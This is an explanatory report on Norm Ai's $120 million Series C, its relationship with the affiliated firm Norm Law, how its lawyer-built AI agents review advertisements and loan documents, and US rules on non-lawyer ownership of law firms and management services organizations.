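# Norm Ai's $120 million funding round and its affiliated law firm

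## What did investors fund in July 2026?

Norm Ai is a New York company that builds AI agents for legal and compliance work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps without a prompt for each one. On 7 July 2026, Norm Ai (2026) announced that it had raised $120 million in a Series C funding round at a valuation of $1.2 billion. Khosla Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm, led the round. Most companies in this field only sell software to lawyers, but Norm Ai also has close ties to Norm Law LLP, a legally separate law firm that relies on its agents.

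In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors. The investors get part ownership, and the company gets cash that it doesn't have to repay as it would a loan. Start-ups usually go through several rounds, starting with a small "seed" round and continuing with Series A, Series B and so on. The valuation is the price that the company and its investors agree to put on the whole business, though outsiders may value it differently. At a valuation of $1.2 billion, $120 million buys about a tenth of the company.

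### The investors

Khosla Ventures was the first institutional investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. LawNext, a trade site on legal technology, reported that this was Khosla's first investment in Norm Ai. Most of the other investors had backed the company before, and they come largely from finance. Blackstone is the world's largest manager of "alternative" investments such as private equity and real estate. Coatue runs hedge funds and venture funds. Bain Capital Ventures is the venture arm of the private investment firm Bain Capital, and Craft Ventures is also a venture capital firm. Vanguard is a very large manager of mutual funds and index funds, New York Life is the largest mutual life insurer in the United States, and TIAA provides retirement income. Tony James, a former president of Blackstone, and Jeff Hammes, a former chairman of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, invested as individuals.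 The law firm Fenwick also invested, and it represented Norm Ai in the same deal.

A company that sells shares privately in the United States has to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Norm Ai did so on 24 June under its legal name, Nomos Ai, Inc. *Nomos AI completes $120 million equity offering under Rule 506(b)* (edgar.tools, 2026) summarises the filing, which lists $119,999,209 raised from 19 investors, with the first sale on 9 June. Norm Ai named only 11 investors in its announcement. The other eight may be backers it left out, or some firms may have invested through several funds. Norm Ai's own timeline, in *Setting the Norms of Agentic Law*, dates the round to June, when the share sales began, while the press dates it to July, when the news came out.

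Several of these investors are also clients. In its announcement, Norm Ai quoted four people, all of whom work for the company or one of its shareholders: its founder, a managing director of Khosla Ventures, the head of legal AI at Blackstone, and a partner at Bain Capital Ventures. It quoted no client that isn't also an investor. The praise may still be accurate, and an investor who uses a product every week probably knows it better than one who has only seen a presentation.

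### Norm Ai and Norm Law

The $120 million went to Norm Ai. Artificial Lawyer's *Norm Ai Raises $120m at $1.2 Bn Valuation* mentions in passing that the business has two parts, a technology company and a law firm, and that the cash "naturally" goes to the technology company.

The difference between them is easiest to see from the client's side. A large company employs its own lawyers, the in-house team, and hires independent law firms, its outside counsel, for deals, disputes and other work the in-house team can't or doesn't want to handle. Outside counsel can be very expensive. Blackstone paid one firm, Kirkland & Ellis, $101.3 million in 2024 and $87.8 million in 2025, according to LLRX's *When Your Biggest Client Starts Eating Your Firm*. Those sums are public only because a Kirkland partner sits on Blackstone's board.

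Norm Ai sells technology to in-house teams, and Norm Law works as outside counsel, according to John Nay, Norm Ai's founder and chief executive, in *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast AI and the Future of Law. He said Norm Ai's agents do much of the work behind the scenes at Norm Law, but the attorneys who practise law do so at the law firm. Blackstone's legal and compliance staff use Norm Ai's agents to review regulated content, and Blackstone also hires Norm Law to represent it. Bain Capital also uses both Norm Ai and Norm Law.

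Norm Ai does not own a law firm. The small print in its *We build the interface between law and AI* describes Norm Law as "an independent law firm" and Norm Ai as its "technology and service provider", which gives no legal advice. Press accounts often fail to distinguish between the two. The Next Web's *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation to build AI-native law* (2026) says the company runs "its own" law firm, and Bloomberg Law's March column *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026) describes Bain Capital, Blackstone and Vanguard as backers of Norm Law itself.

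The distinction between Norm Ai and Norm Law matters because of who can own a law firm. A law firm traditionally belongs to its partners, senior lawyers who own shares and divide the profits. Most US states forbid anyone who isn't a lawyer to own any part of one, so Khosla Ventures could not simply have bought a tenth of Norm Law. The two are easy to confuse because the podcast's host introduced Nay as founder and chief executive of both, and Norm Ai now talks about the firms that it builds and powers. Both use the word "affiliated", which is accurate.

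### From compliance software to a law firm

Nay, a computer scientist, founded Norm Ai in July 2023 after about a decade of research on AI and law, most recently at Stanford. He had also taught the first AI course at New York University's law school and started an investment software company, Brooklyn Investment Group, which the asset manager Nuveen, part of TIAA, bought in July 2025.

Norm Ai originally turned regulations into agents that checked whether content or an action complied with them. It sold these agents to chief compliance officers, a business that had little to do with representing clients. In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Norm AI Raised $11.1 Million With Aim to Aid Compliance Chiefs* (2024), Nay said he wanted to work on "public law and regulation, rather than private law and contracts". Investors funded that plan in three rounds before the law firm existed.

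| Announced | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Total raised, by the company's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Seed | $11.1 million | Coatue | not given |
| June 2024 | Series A | $27 million | Coatue | more than $38 million |
| March 2025 | No letter given | $48 million | Coatue | $87 million |
| November 2025 | Investment by Blackstone | $50 million | Blackstone | more than $140 million |
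| July 2026 | Series C | $120 million | Khosla Ventures | more than $260 million |

The seed figures come from Norm Ai (2024), and the Series A date comes from SiliconANGLE's *Norm Ai raises $27M to help businesses handle regulatory compliance* (2024). For the $48 million round, Norm Ai (2025) listed Coatue first without calling it the lead, but SiliconANGLE's *AI agent-powered compliance automation startup Norm Ai raises $48M* (2025) names Coatue as the lead. As with the Series C, the date on Norm Ai's timeline, January 2025, differs from the announcement date, 11 March.

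The amounts in the table add up to $256.1 million, and Coverager's *Norm Ai raises $120 million at $1.2 billion valuation* gives a total of $256 million. The company's figure of "more than $260 million" is about $4 million higher. Most of the gap dates from November 2025, when the announced rounds came to $136 million but the company counted more than $140 million. Nay's *Norm Law* mentions that Henry Kravis, a founder of the private equity firm KKR, invested at about that time but doesn't give the amount. His investment may well account for the difference.

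Norm Ai's business changed in November 2025, when Blackstone invested its $50 million through two of its investment vehicles and Norm Law opened in New York to serve financial companies. Blackstone also helped Norm Ai shape the legal services it would later buy. LawNext reported at the time that a committee of former officials and executives would guide the firm, including Ben Lawsky, formerly New York's chief financial regulator, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner. By then, Norm Ai had more than 35 "legal engineers", trained lawyers who build, test and refine its agents full time and do not practise law.

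A two-month-old law firm has no reputation of its own, and the quickest way to get one is to hire lawyers who are already well known. In January 2026 Mike Schmidtberger joined Norm Law as chairman, partner and head of the investment funds and regulatory practice. He had spent 35 years at Sidley Austin, the sixth-largest law firm in the world by revenue, and chaired its executive committee from 2018 to April 2025. Sidley's annual revenue doubled in that time, from about $2 billion to $4 billion, according to Norm Law (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces 'Future,' Joining AI Law Firm* (2026) reports that Sidley requires its chair to step aside after turning 65, and that Schmidtberger had retired from Sidley the month before he joined Norm Law. Two more partners joined with him: David Sorin, formerly of Brown Rudnick, for private equity and venture capital, and Mike Rupe, formerly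 of Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft, for private credit. Interviewed for the same article, Nay would not say how many clients Norm Law had.

More than a dozen partners had joined Norm Law by August. Alan Weil, Sidley's former global head of real estate, arrived in April (Monterose, 2026, *Norm Law Taps Ex-Sidley Partner To Lead Real Estate Team*). Jay Baris, an investment funds lawyer, followed from Sidley in May. At the end of that month, Norm Law opened a practice for start-ups and venture capital, led by Sam Lipson, from the law firm Pillsbury, and Justin Rattigan, former general counsel of Bain Capital Ventures (Chowdhry, 2026, *Norm Law*). Three partners in tax and real estate joined after the Series C, followed by John Budetti, a former funds partner at Kirkland & Ellis, to co-head the practice that advises private investment funds.

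On 11 August the firm and the company together opened an office in Washington, D.C. Lipson and Rattigan opened it with two new partners, Katelyn Kimber and Lindsey Savage. Kimber advises private funds. Savage previously ran commercial contracts at Blackstone, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026). So two of the Series C investors have now supplied the firm with both partners and work.

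By the summer of 2026, Norm Law was handling property deals, investment fund formation, venture financings and private equity transactions, and advising on SEC rules. Apart from the SEC work, this is mostly the private law and contract work that Nay had set aside in 2024. Norm Ai still sells compliance agents, but the investors who joined in the Series C funded a much broader business than the one Coatue first backed.

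### The $30 trillion figure

Nearly every account of the deal repeats that clients with more than $30 trillion in assets under management use Norm Ai. Assets under management are the investments that a firm looks after for other people, such as pension savers or the buyers of a mutual fund. Norm Ai adds up the total for each institution that uses its technology, regardless of how much they use it. Blackstone alone contributes more than $1 trillion, and would contribute the same amount if it used a single agent for a single task.

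None of that money passes through Norm Ai or counts as its revenue. The figure also doesn't show how many clients the company has, since a handful of the largest asset managers would be enough to reach it. Nay was already citing "over $30 trillion" in the letter that announced Norm Law's launch, so the figure describes the users of Norm Ai's software, not the law firm's clients. It does support the more modest claim that some very large and closely regulated institutions use the company's agents, which is an achievement for a three-year-old start-up.

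Norm Ai also added up its investors' assets when it announced its Series A, for a total of $5.75 trillion. The figure for its clients' assets has since grown, and Norm Ai's *About Norm* now gives it as more than $35 trillion.

### What the money is for

Norm Ai said it would use the Series C to hire faster, cover more areas of legal practice, and develop its supervisory agents, which are AI agents that check the work or conduct of other AI agents against legal rules and company policy. For example, a bank could use one to monitor what its own agent tells customers about investments. Norm Ai did not announce how it would divide the $120 million among these uses.

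The second use is odd because practice areas belong to a law firm and the money went to a technology company. LawNext more explicitly listed hiring senior attorneys and expanding Norm Law's coverage among the round's purposes. The investment is therefore meant to help Norm Law grow, even though the investors hold shares only in Norm Ai. Artificial Lawyer expects Norm Ai and Norm Law to compete for the large traditional firms' share of the market, reasoning that no one raises this much money to leave it unspent.

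Nay has since extended his plans beyond law. In his founder's note on the company's website, he treats Norm Law as the hardest available test of a platform that could run "high-stakes professional services firms more broadly". He expects other types of firm to serve the same clients alongside it.

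## How do Norm Ai's agents do legal work?

Norm Ai builds its agents on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. If someone gives such a model a regulation and an advertisement and asks whether the advertisement complies, the answer may well be right, but it is hard to tell which requirements the model checked. Norm Ai has lawyers split the question into many small ones in advance, so that the model answers each one separately and a person can review each answer.

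### From a rule to an agent

The company's best-documented example is the SEC's marketing rule, which governs how investment advisers advertise. In Norm Ai's *What is a Regulatory AI Agent?* (2025), Nay said the document was about 430 pages long and described turning it into a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The questions include whether the advertisement mentions past results and, if so, over what period and whether before or after fees. At the end of the tree, the agent reports whether the advertisement complies and, if it doesn't, why not and how to fix it.

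Ordinary software can answer some of these questions, such as whether a required disclosure is there. It can't apply the rule's test of whether a claim is "fair and balanced". At those points the program calls a language model, as Nay explained in a lecture summarised in Vanderbilt Law's *Converting Regulations into AI Agents*. Lawyers write guidance for each of these calls beforehand. This takes a lot of work at the start, but the same tree can then serve every company subject to the rule.

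The lawyers who build the trees are called legal engineers. Norm Ai's programmers built a "no-code" tool, the Legal Engineering Automation Platform, in which these lawyers could assemble an agent themselves by clicking and dragging. In most software projects, an expert has to explain the subject to a programmer, and some of the meaning gets lost. According to Norm Ai's *What is Legal Engineering?* (2025), a legal engineer who changes the encoded version of a public rule must have a second certified legal engineer review the change. Software companies check new code in much the same way.

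The legal engineers then test the agents. Paul Healy, who runs the legal engineering team, writes in *Legal Engineering Two Years In* (2026) that in late 2024 they began to measure the agents' performance systematically, comparing results across several language models and for different clients. They also test the agents against their own knowledge and that of Norm Law's partners, according to Nay (2026) in *legal quants on wall st*. The obvious way to do this is to run an agent on old documents whose problems an experienced lawyer already knows, and to correct the checks that missed something.

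The method has changed quickly. In 2024 the legal engineers built frameworks with hundreds of components by hand. By early 2026 they were writing software themselves with AI coding tools, and by April they were building chains of agents that handle longer legal analysis. The decision tree therefore describes the early compliance agents well, but it may not fit the newer agents that work on deals.

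Norm Ai has not published a finished tree, the documents it tests on or the scores. Nor has it named the language models it uses, though they evidently come from other companies, since Healy describes Norm Ai's own tools as sitting "on top of external AI infrastructure". Law Gazette's *The way that AI-native law firms handle legal tasks and processes* describes firms of this type as built on proprietary technology rather than on general models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. This is only partly true of Norm Ai, whose own technology consists of the tools, the encoded legal knowledge and the tests.

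### Checking an advertisement

Suppose an investment adviser wants to publish a web page with four claims. The claims in this table are invented, but they closely follow examples the SEC gave in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (Federal Register, 2021) when it adopted the marketing rule.

| Claim on the page | Possible problem under the rule | What the agent would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| "All our portfolio managers are chartered analysts" | The adviser must reasonably believe it can prove this if the SEC asks | The managers' qualifications |
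| "Every one of our clients made a profit" | True but misleading if the adviser has only two clients | How many clients there are |
| "Our fund gained 9% in two months" | The period is generally too short to be fair | The fund's longer record |
| Case studies of three successful investments | Unfair if similar investments lost money and the page omits them | The adviser's other investments |

The web page contains none of the information in the last column, so an agent that read only the page could tell that a claim needed support but not whether the support existed. Norm Ai's compliance product therefore includes a "Fact Bank", a store of statements that the client has verified. The agent checks each claim against the client's documents. Norm Ai's *Regulated Content Review* says that if the agent finds no authoritative source, it flags the gap instead of writing something of its own. The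 case studies are harder to check because the agent would need a list of investments that the page doesn't mention.

For each problem, the agent cites the rule, gives its reason and suggests a change. For the case studies, it could suggest adding the whole fund's performance over the same period, which the SEC named as an acceptable solution. A compliance officer then accepts, edits or overrides the suggestion, and the system records the decision. This example reaches the second of three levels of automation that Bain Capital Ventures' *Norm Ai Is Using AI to Clean Up the ‘Sludge’* describes: finding the problems, listing the remedies, and carrying them out.

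The SEC deliberately left the meaning of "fair and balanced" open. What an adviser must disclose depends on the circumstances, including the audience, and a page for professional investors may need less explanation than one for the public. Two careful companies could reasonably interpret the standard differently, so Norm Ai gives its agents two layers. The base layer contains the analysis that applies to everyone, and the client overlay adds one company's own interpretation, internal policies and risk tolerance. Healy uses the "fair and balanced" test as his example, and Norm Ai uses the same two layers for every subsection of every regulation on its platform.

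Someone also has to keep the base layer up to date. On 15 January 2026 the SEC's staff published a new interpretation of how advisers may show "net" performance, meaning returns after fees. An adviser that plans to charge new clients more than earlier ones paid is not always required to recalculate the old returns using the higher fees, according to Kirkland AIM's *SEC Softens Model Net Performance Requirements* (2026). The staff will look at the whole advertisement instead. An agent with a fixed check for the higher fees would have been wrong from that day on, and fixing it would mean replacing the check with a judgement. Norm Ai's published sample timetable for a legal engineer starts at nine in the morning with a review of regulators' updates.

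Marketers at the insurer Prudential Financial used AI to produce five to ten times as much content as before, and the compliance team couldn't keep up. Marketers now run their drafts through Norm Ai first, and human reviewers do the final check. In an interview with Norm Ai (2026), Prudential's head of marketing strategy put the accuracy at "almost 100%". Norm Ai also advertises that the share of material compliance staff reject falls by more than 80%, and the total time taken by more than 90%. It gives no method or sample for any of these figures. The fall in rejections is particularly hard to interpret, because it could mean that marketers fix their mistakes earlier, which is the purpose of the product, or that reviewers have come to trust the agent and look less closely.

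### The people who build the agents

Nay told AI and the Future of Law that most legal engineers join after about five years as associates, the salaried lawyers below partner level, at other law firms. Almost none have written much code. In a job advertisement, *Legal Engineer* (2025), Norm Ai asked for a degree from a top US law school and at least three years' practice, and offered $175,000 to $225,000 a year plus equity. New recruits train for several weeks and can't build anything for clients until they pass a certification. The team had grown to 50 by April 2026.

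The second group, the software and AI engineers, builds what the legal engineers can't, including the "harness", the software that supplies a language model with documents and tools and controls what it does. The third group is Norm Law's own attorneys, from senior associates to partners with decades of experience. They know which terms the other side will usually give up and which clauses cause trouble years later, and very little of this is in any regulation. All three groups work together in One World Trade Center, where a partner and a legal engineer might plan how an agent should handle a task.

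In his April article, Nay claimed that the people who test the agents also use them on live legal work, and that pure technology companies lack this feedback. The first claim is true of the partners but not of the legal engineers, who do not practise law. They learn how an agent performed on a deal from the attorneys who handled it. Norm Law's attorneys, however, now also take the legal engineers' training and help build the agents they supervise.

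### One deal, step by step

A contract is harder to check than an advertisement in one respect, because no public rule defines a good contract. Whether a contract is good depends on what the two sides agreed, what is normal for that kind of deal and what the client cares about. So the base agent for a type of deal has to be built largely from the partners' experience, and the client overlay from that client's past deals, contracts and preferences.

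Nay's own example, on the podcast, was a set of deal documents that arrived at midnight and that an agent had finished analysing by 12:35. He didn't specify the deal. Suppose, then, that a property fund is borrowing $80 million to buy warehouses, and that the lender's lawyers have just emailed the first draft of the loan agreement to Norm Law. (The terms that follow are invented.)

The agent starts work without being asked. It compares the draft with the term sheet, a short document in which the two sides set out the main terms before the lawyers write the full contract. The term sheet lets the fund repay the loan early for a fee of 1%. The draft sets the fee at 2%, so the agent flags the difference, whether it is a slip or an attempt to get a better price.

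The agent then turns to points the term sheet doesn't cover. The draft gives the fund ten days to fix a broken promise before the lender can demand the whole $80 million back. The base agent, which contains the partners' view that thirty days is usual for this kind of loan, flags the clause as worse than normal. The client overlay shows how much this matters to the fund, whose last four loans all allowed thirty days and whose playbook, the written guide to its negotiating positions, requires its lawyers to insist on that. The draft also sends any dispute to the New York courts. The fund has accepted this every time, so the agent puts it at the bottom of the list.

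In the morning, an attorney at Norm Law reads the draft alongside the agent's list. She may have information that the agent lacks. Perhaps the seller of the warehouses has another buyer, and the fund would rather pay the 2% than lose a week arguing. She decides what to raise, talks to the client and approves the reply. A licensed lawyer approves everything Norm Law sends out, though how thoroughly she has to check the agent's work is a difficult question.

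At a traditional firm, an associate would have done the first pass, possibly overnight. Chambers' *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* concludes that Norm Law wants to recreate the associates' layer in software rather than remove it. Nay calls the agents "digital associates" and points out that when a human associate leaves, the firm loses everything that person had learned about the client. The agent stays, and once the warehouse loan closes, the loan's terms can go into the overlay for next time.

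Past deals need to be added with some care, because they show what a client accepted, which may not be what it wanted. If the fund gives way on the ten days because it is in a hurry, the next agent could treat ten days as acceptable. Somebody has to write down the circumstances for the agent to have them, whereas a good associate would remember them.

Norm Ai has not published a worked example of its agents' work on a real deal. It has announced at least one deal that could serve as an example. In September 2026, Norm Law advised Khosla Ventures, which led Norm Ai's Series C, on a $51 million financing of Asymm Labs. The announcement, in Norm Ai's list of publications, doesn't describe what the agents did.

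### Agents and assistants

Most lawyers who use AI have an assistant, which Nay calls a copilot. With an assistant, the loan agreement would sit in the inbox until the attorney woke up. She would upload it with the term sheet, ask how they differ, and follow up with questions. If she wanted the assistant to consider the fund's last four loans, she would have to find and add them, and explain what the fund cares about. The agent might use the same language model, but other people had done the preparation earlier, and the work started automatically.

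Nay grants that assistants save time and that the results are usually very good. But he calls this "throwaway work" because each deal benefits little from the last, whereas he says an agent improves from matter to matter.

Lawyers reused their work long before AI, by keeping model contracts and copying from old deals, and they can reuse prompts and instructions just as easily. According to OpenAI, the bank BNY has a "Contract Review Assistant" that cuts the legal review of a vendor contract from four hours to one, and BNY uses it on more than 3,000 contracts a year. BNY counts this assistant among its agents, which shows how loosely people use the words "assistant" and "agent". Norm Ai's method isn't unique. *The rise of the Legal Engineer*, from the traditional law firm Simmons & Simmons, separates the judgement in a piece of legal work from the steps that stay the same each time, and recommends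 building reusable products around those steps. *Legal Engineers are Building the New Standard*, from Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, reports that legal engineers now work in law firms, companies' legal departments and technology companies.

Work is thrown away when nobody organises it for reuse. A busy lawyer using a chat window probably throws away a lot of it, while Norm Ai pays 50 people to prevent that. This gives the company an advantage, but a rival could hire as many people to do the same.

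The claim that the agents improve is plausible but unproven. The language model itself probably doesn't learn from each deal, although Nay talks of having "pre-trained, in a way" an agent on a client's preferences. In its compliance product, Norm Ai makes a point of updating the rules without retraining the model, and it probably does the same for deals. If so, the agent would get better because the client's file gets longer and because legal engineers correct the checks, both of which depend on people continuing to do the work. A simple test would be to compare the number of corrections attorneys make on a client's first and tenth deals, but Norm Ai has published no such comparison.

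Some of the company's work has also become outdated quickly. In October 2025 it presented its no-code platform as the centre of legal engineering, but within about six months the legal engineers were writing code. Healy says the training course changes every month. The client overlays and the tests will probably outlast the tools, since a fund's views on early repayment don't change when a better language model comes out.

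Nay's other, stronger argument for agents is that their work is easier to evaluate. When a lawyer works with an AI assistant, the result mixes their work, and it's hard to tell afterwards which parts the AI got right. An agent does a defined task before the lawyer works on it, so Norm Ai can measure what the agent does well and what it misses, improve the weak parts, and tell the attorney what to check most carefully. An assistant with a fixed set of instructions could be tested the same way, but few lawyers use one so consistently.

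### What Norm Law takes on

In July 2026 Nay said the company was building agents for Norm Law's work in property, investment funds, private equity, venture capital and SEC regulation. The property work includes loans, and the fund work includes registered funds, which are open to the public. These areas matched the specialties of Norm Law's partners.

Norm Law has also hired lawyers in two areas that Nay didn't list. Norm Law (2026) announced a head of tax on 16 July, and Pulse 2.0's *Norm Law Adds Ben Nager, Shelley Azizi, And Jack McCann* reports that a team that handles securities rules in all 50 states has joined. Large financial clients need most of this work repeatedly, which suits agents that rely on past examples. For example, a fund manager may form several similar funds in a few years and make the same filings for each.

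Nay ruled out two kinds of work for now. One is "bet-the-company" work, on which a company's survival depends, such as a lawsuit that could bankrupt it. He gave no reason, but such matters are rare and vary widely, so there would be few past examples to build an agent from, and an oversight could be ruinous. Norm Law agrees its prices beforehand, so he also ruled out work whose extent neither the firm nor the client can estimate in advance.

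Norm Law currently offers roughly the services that an investment firm needs outside litigation, although one of the podcast's hosts introduced it as a "full-service" firm. When the hosts asked whether it handled disputes, Nay listed its transactional, fund and regulatory work. His list did not include litigation, employment law, criminal defence or patents.

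## How can investors back a law practice they are not allowed to own?

Clients hire Norm Law, but the Series C investors bought shares in Norm Ai. Most of them could not own part of the law firm because of Rule 5.4, one of the professional rules that US lawyers must follow to keep their licences. The American Bar Association publishes a model version, and each state adopts its own. According to a committee of the Utah State Courts, the model rule bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers, forming a partnership with them if any of its business is practising law, letting them interfere with the lawyer's judgment, or practising in a for-profit firm that non-lawyers own or control. A law firm can still pay its secretaries, rent an office and buy software.

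The rule exists mainly because an investor and a client can want different things. Suppose the lawyers reviewing the warehouse loan described earlier need another week to do the job properly. The extra week benefits the property fund but reduces the law firm owners' profit, because the fund agreed the price in advance. A partner who cuts the review short breaks a duty to the client and could lose her licence, while an investor who presses her to do it has no such duty or licence. Lawyers can also put this kind of pressure on each other. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1291* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that a lawyer who takes part of a fee without doing enough of the work may press a colleague to "cut corners or settle too early".

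Critics reply that Rule 5.4 doesn't address partners' own financial incentives, since a partner who bills by the hour earns more when a deal drags on. The rule also makes it harder for law firms to invest. Most pay out their profits to the partners each year, so spending on technology reduces current partners' income to benefit future ones, as the March column in Bloomberg Law argues. The ban may also limit the help available to ordinary people. *Relaxing the Ban on Non-Lawyer Ownership*, from Stanford's Rhode Center, reports that after Utah and Arizona relaxed the ban, LegalZoom and Rocket Lawyer, which sell legal documents online, chose to come under the new regulations so that they could hire lawyers.

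Rule 5.4 is easiest to defend for clients who can't judge a lawyer's work, such as accident victims who pick a firm from an advertisement. Blackstone has its own legal department and needs the protection much less, but the rule makes no exception for large clients.

### New York's version

Norm Law is a New York firm, and New York bars lawyers from practising in a for-profit firm if a non-lawyer owns "any interest" in it. The only exception lets a dead lawyer's estate keep the lawyer's share for a reasonable time.

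The New York rule also bars a non-lawyer from being a director or officer of a law firm, or from holding a similar position, so titles matter. The podcast hosts introduced Nay as head of both Norm Ai and Norm Law, but the Series C announcement (Norm Ai, 2026) calls him chief executive only of Norm Ai. Unless he has a law licence, he couldn't lawfully run Norm Law, although he can run its supplier, Norm Ai, and discuss the firm in interviews.

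New York relaxed one part of the rule on 10 November 2025, the month Norm Law opened. A New York lawyer may now divide a fee with a law firm that has non-lawyer owners, if that firm's home jurisdiction allows such owners and no non-lawyer interferes with the New York lawyer's judgment. The ordinary rule for splitting a fee between firms still applies. Each lawyer's share must be proportional to the work done, or the lawyers must accept joint responsibility for the case in writing. The client must know and agree to the shares, and the total fee must not be excessive.

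The State Bar's ethics committee explained the change in Opinion 1291, issued on 30 January 2026. The opinion concerned a New York tax lawyer considering retirement who wanted to help set up a law firm in Arizona, which two family trusts would own and his son, also a lawyer, would manage. The committee decided that a New York lawyer could hold a financial interest in such a firm, and that the father could receive part of its fees on the conditions above. The son could manage the firm and practise there, but could not work on matters whose main effect was clearly in New York.

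None of this helps Norm Law much. The new rule allows a New York lawyer to divide fees with another law firm, but Norm Ai is not a law firm. It also does not allow a firm with outside owners to practise in New York, where most of Norm Law's clients are.

### Two routes for outside money

Arizona took the more direct route by abolishing Rule 5.4 from 1 January 2021. It now licenses "alternative business structures" (ABSs), law firms that non-lawyers may own. An investor in one can hold shares and take profits much as in any other company. Few other places allow this. Holland & Knight's *Law Firm Structure & Regulation Heat Map* lists Puerto Rico as permitting outside owners since January 2026, and Utah and Washington State as running limited trials. In 2025, Utah narrowed its trial to businesses that substantially help people who can't easily get legal services.

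Washington, D.C., has had a narrower exception for more than 30 years. Non-lawyers may hold an interest in a law firm there if they agree to follow the lawyers' professional rules and the firm does only legal work. The D.C. Bar has proposed requiring only that legal work be the firm's "principal" purpose. Norm Law's new office in the city doesn't bring the firm under this exception, because outside court proceedings, a lawyer licensed only in New York remains subject to New York's rules.

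The other route leaves the lawyers owning the law firm and puts investors' money into a separate company, called a management services organization (MSO). The MSO runs the firm's back office under a long contract, while the lawyers keep control of legal work. The idea comes from health care, where many US states allow only doctors to own medical practices, as L.E.K. Consulting's *How Legal MSOs Are Restructuring Law Firm Operations* explains. Investors now use MSOs to fund AI-native law firms too, according to a Financial Times article summarised in Holland & Knight's *How AI Is Powering New Law Firm Structures* (2026). Traditional firms also use them. In May 2026 the Los Angeles firm Massumi + Consoli sold a stake in its back office, partly to pay for AI, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Law Firm Sells Back-Office Stake to Investors* (2026).

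An MSO doesn't need an ABS licence, but its legal status varies by state. Texas's ethics committee addressed MSOs for law firms in Opinion 706, in February 2025. Lawyers who work on these deals describe it in a Mondaq commentary as the first opinion to address them directly. Texas lets a law firm pay its MSO a flat fee, or the MSO's costs plus a margin, but not a percentage of revenue.

New York has no opinion directly about MSOs, so Holland & Knight relies on a 2015 opinion from the New York City Bar that let law firms use outside companies for payroll and benefits. The comparison is reasonable, but a payroll company does much less than some MSOs. Milan Markovic, a law professor at Texas A&M University, called MSOs "a bit of a gray area" in Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Funder Certum Launches MSO Aimed at Mass Tort Firms*, especially in the details of individual contracts, where the price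 is usually the most important detail.

### A flat fee and a percentage

Suppose a law firm earns $10 million a year (all figures here are invented) and buys its AI agents and office services from a technology company that outside investors own. The firm's contract could require it to pay either a flat $6 million a year or 60% of its revenue.

| Law firm's revenue | Flat fee: company gets | Flat fee: firm has left | 60%: company gets | 60%: firm has left |
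|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $6 million | $4 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| $5 million | $6 million, if the firm can pay | $1 million short | $3 million | $2 million |
| $20 million | $6 million | $14 million | $12 million | $8 million |

Both contracts produce the same payments in the first year, but the payments differ once another client pays $100,000 for a deal. Under the percentage contract, $60,000 of that goes to the technology company, so its investors gain each time the law firm takes on a client or raises a price. This gives them a share of the legal fees, which Rule 5.4 forbids. Under the flat contract, they get nothing extra from the new client.

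If revenue halves, though, the lawful contract is much worse for the law firm. It owes $6 million but has earned only $5 million, and it still has to pay its lawyers. The percentage contract would have left it with $2 million. A flat fee prevents fee sharing, but it doesn't make a law firm independent of its supplier. The technology company would have to decide whether to wait for its money, lower the price or switch off the agents, and the lawyers might find it hard to ignore its wishes in the meantime.

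It also matters whether the fee stays flat. If the technology company cuts the fee to $3 million after a bad year and raises it to $12 million after a very good one, the two sides effectively have an unwritten version of the 60% contract.

Per-use pricing raises a similar problem for firms that charge by the deal, as Norm Law does. If a firm charged $50,000 for each loan it handled and paid its supplier $30,000 for each loan the agents reviewed, the supplier would get 60% of the revenue, even if the contract didn't tie the fee to revenue. Many ordinary suppliers charge by use, so this price wouldn't automatically break the rule, but a regulator would probably want to know how the two sides set it.

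### What is known about Norm Ai's contract

The contract between Norm Ai and Norm Law is not public, but the companies have described parts of their relationship. In the letter that launched Norm Law, Nay wrote that Norm Ai had developed the process the firm uses to adapt and supervise the agents. He later told AI and the Future of Law that Norm Ai also helps add client-specific information to them. Norm Ai's home page, *Agentic Law*, presents Norm Law as one of three parts of its legal AI business, alongside technology and consulting.

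Norm Law depends on Norm Ai more than most law firms depend on a software company. A law firm could switch word processors, but if Norm Law split from Norm Ai, it would lose the agents that do the first pass of its work, and possibly its name. Even with this dependence, Norm Law could belong entirely to its lawyers.

The undisclosed terms include the price and how the two sides set it, the length of the contract, and whether Norm Law could take its agents elsewhere. It is also not known whether Norm Law's partners own shares in Norm Ai. Rule 5.4 would allow this because it restricts who can own law firms, not what lawyers can invest in, but the shares would give the partners a personal interest in their firm's main supplier.

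One reported purpose of the Series C was to help Norm Law hire senior lawyers, but it is also unclear how money raised by Norm Ai would do so. Norm Ai could lend the firm money at a fixed interest rate, or charge it very little while the firm is new. Either could be lawful, depending on the terms.

Neither company calls Norm Ai an MSO. Norm Ai may handle Norm Law's payroll, billing and marketing, as a typical MSO would, or it may supply only the agents and the people who build them. The label may not matter much, because two states passed laws in 2026 that define an MSO by what it does.

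### Colorado's law

Colorado's House Bill 26-1421 turns the main bans of Rule 5.4 into a statute and adds penalties. It had support from both parties and passed the state senate by 33 votes to 2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Fee Sharing with Nonlawyers in Legal Practice* (2026). The governor signed it on 4 June 2026, and it took effect on 12 August. It expires on 1 September 2029 unless the legislature renews it.

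Colorado's *House Bill 26-1421* bars a law firm from paying an MSO an amount that depends on the firm's fees, revenue or profits, or on the results of its cases. Flat and hourly payments remain legal. In the invented example, the act would allow the $6 million contract but not the 60% contract. Calling the 60% a "licence fee" wouldn't help, because the act applies however the parties describe the payment.

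The act covers work on any legal right that arises even partly in Colorado, wherever the lawyer is. A New York firm that handled the purchase of a Denver warehouse would probably have to comply. Much of Norm Law's SEC work is probably exempt, because the act excludes work that solely concerns administrative matters under federal law or before a federal agency.

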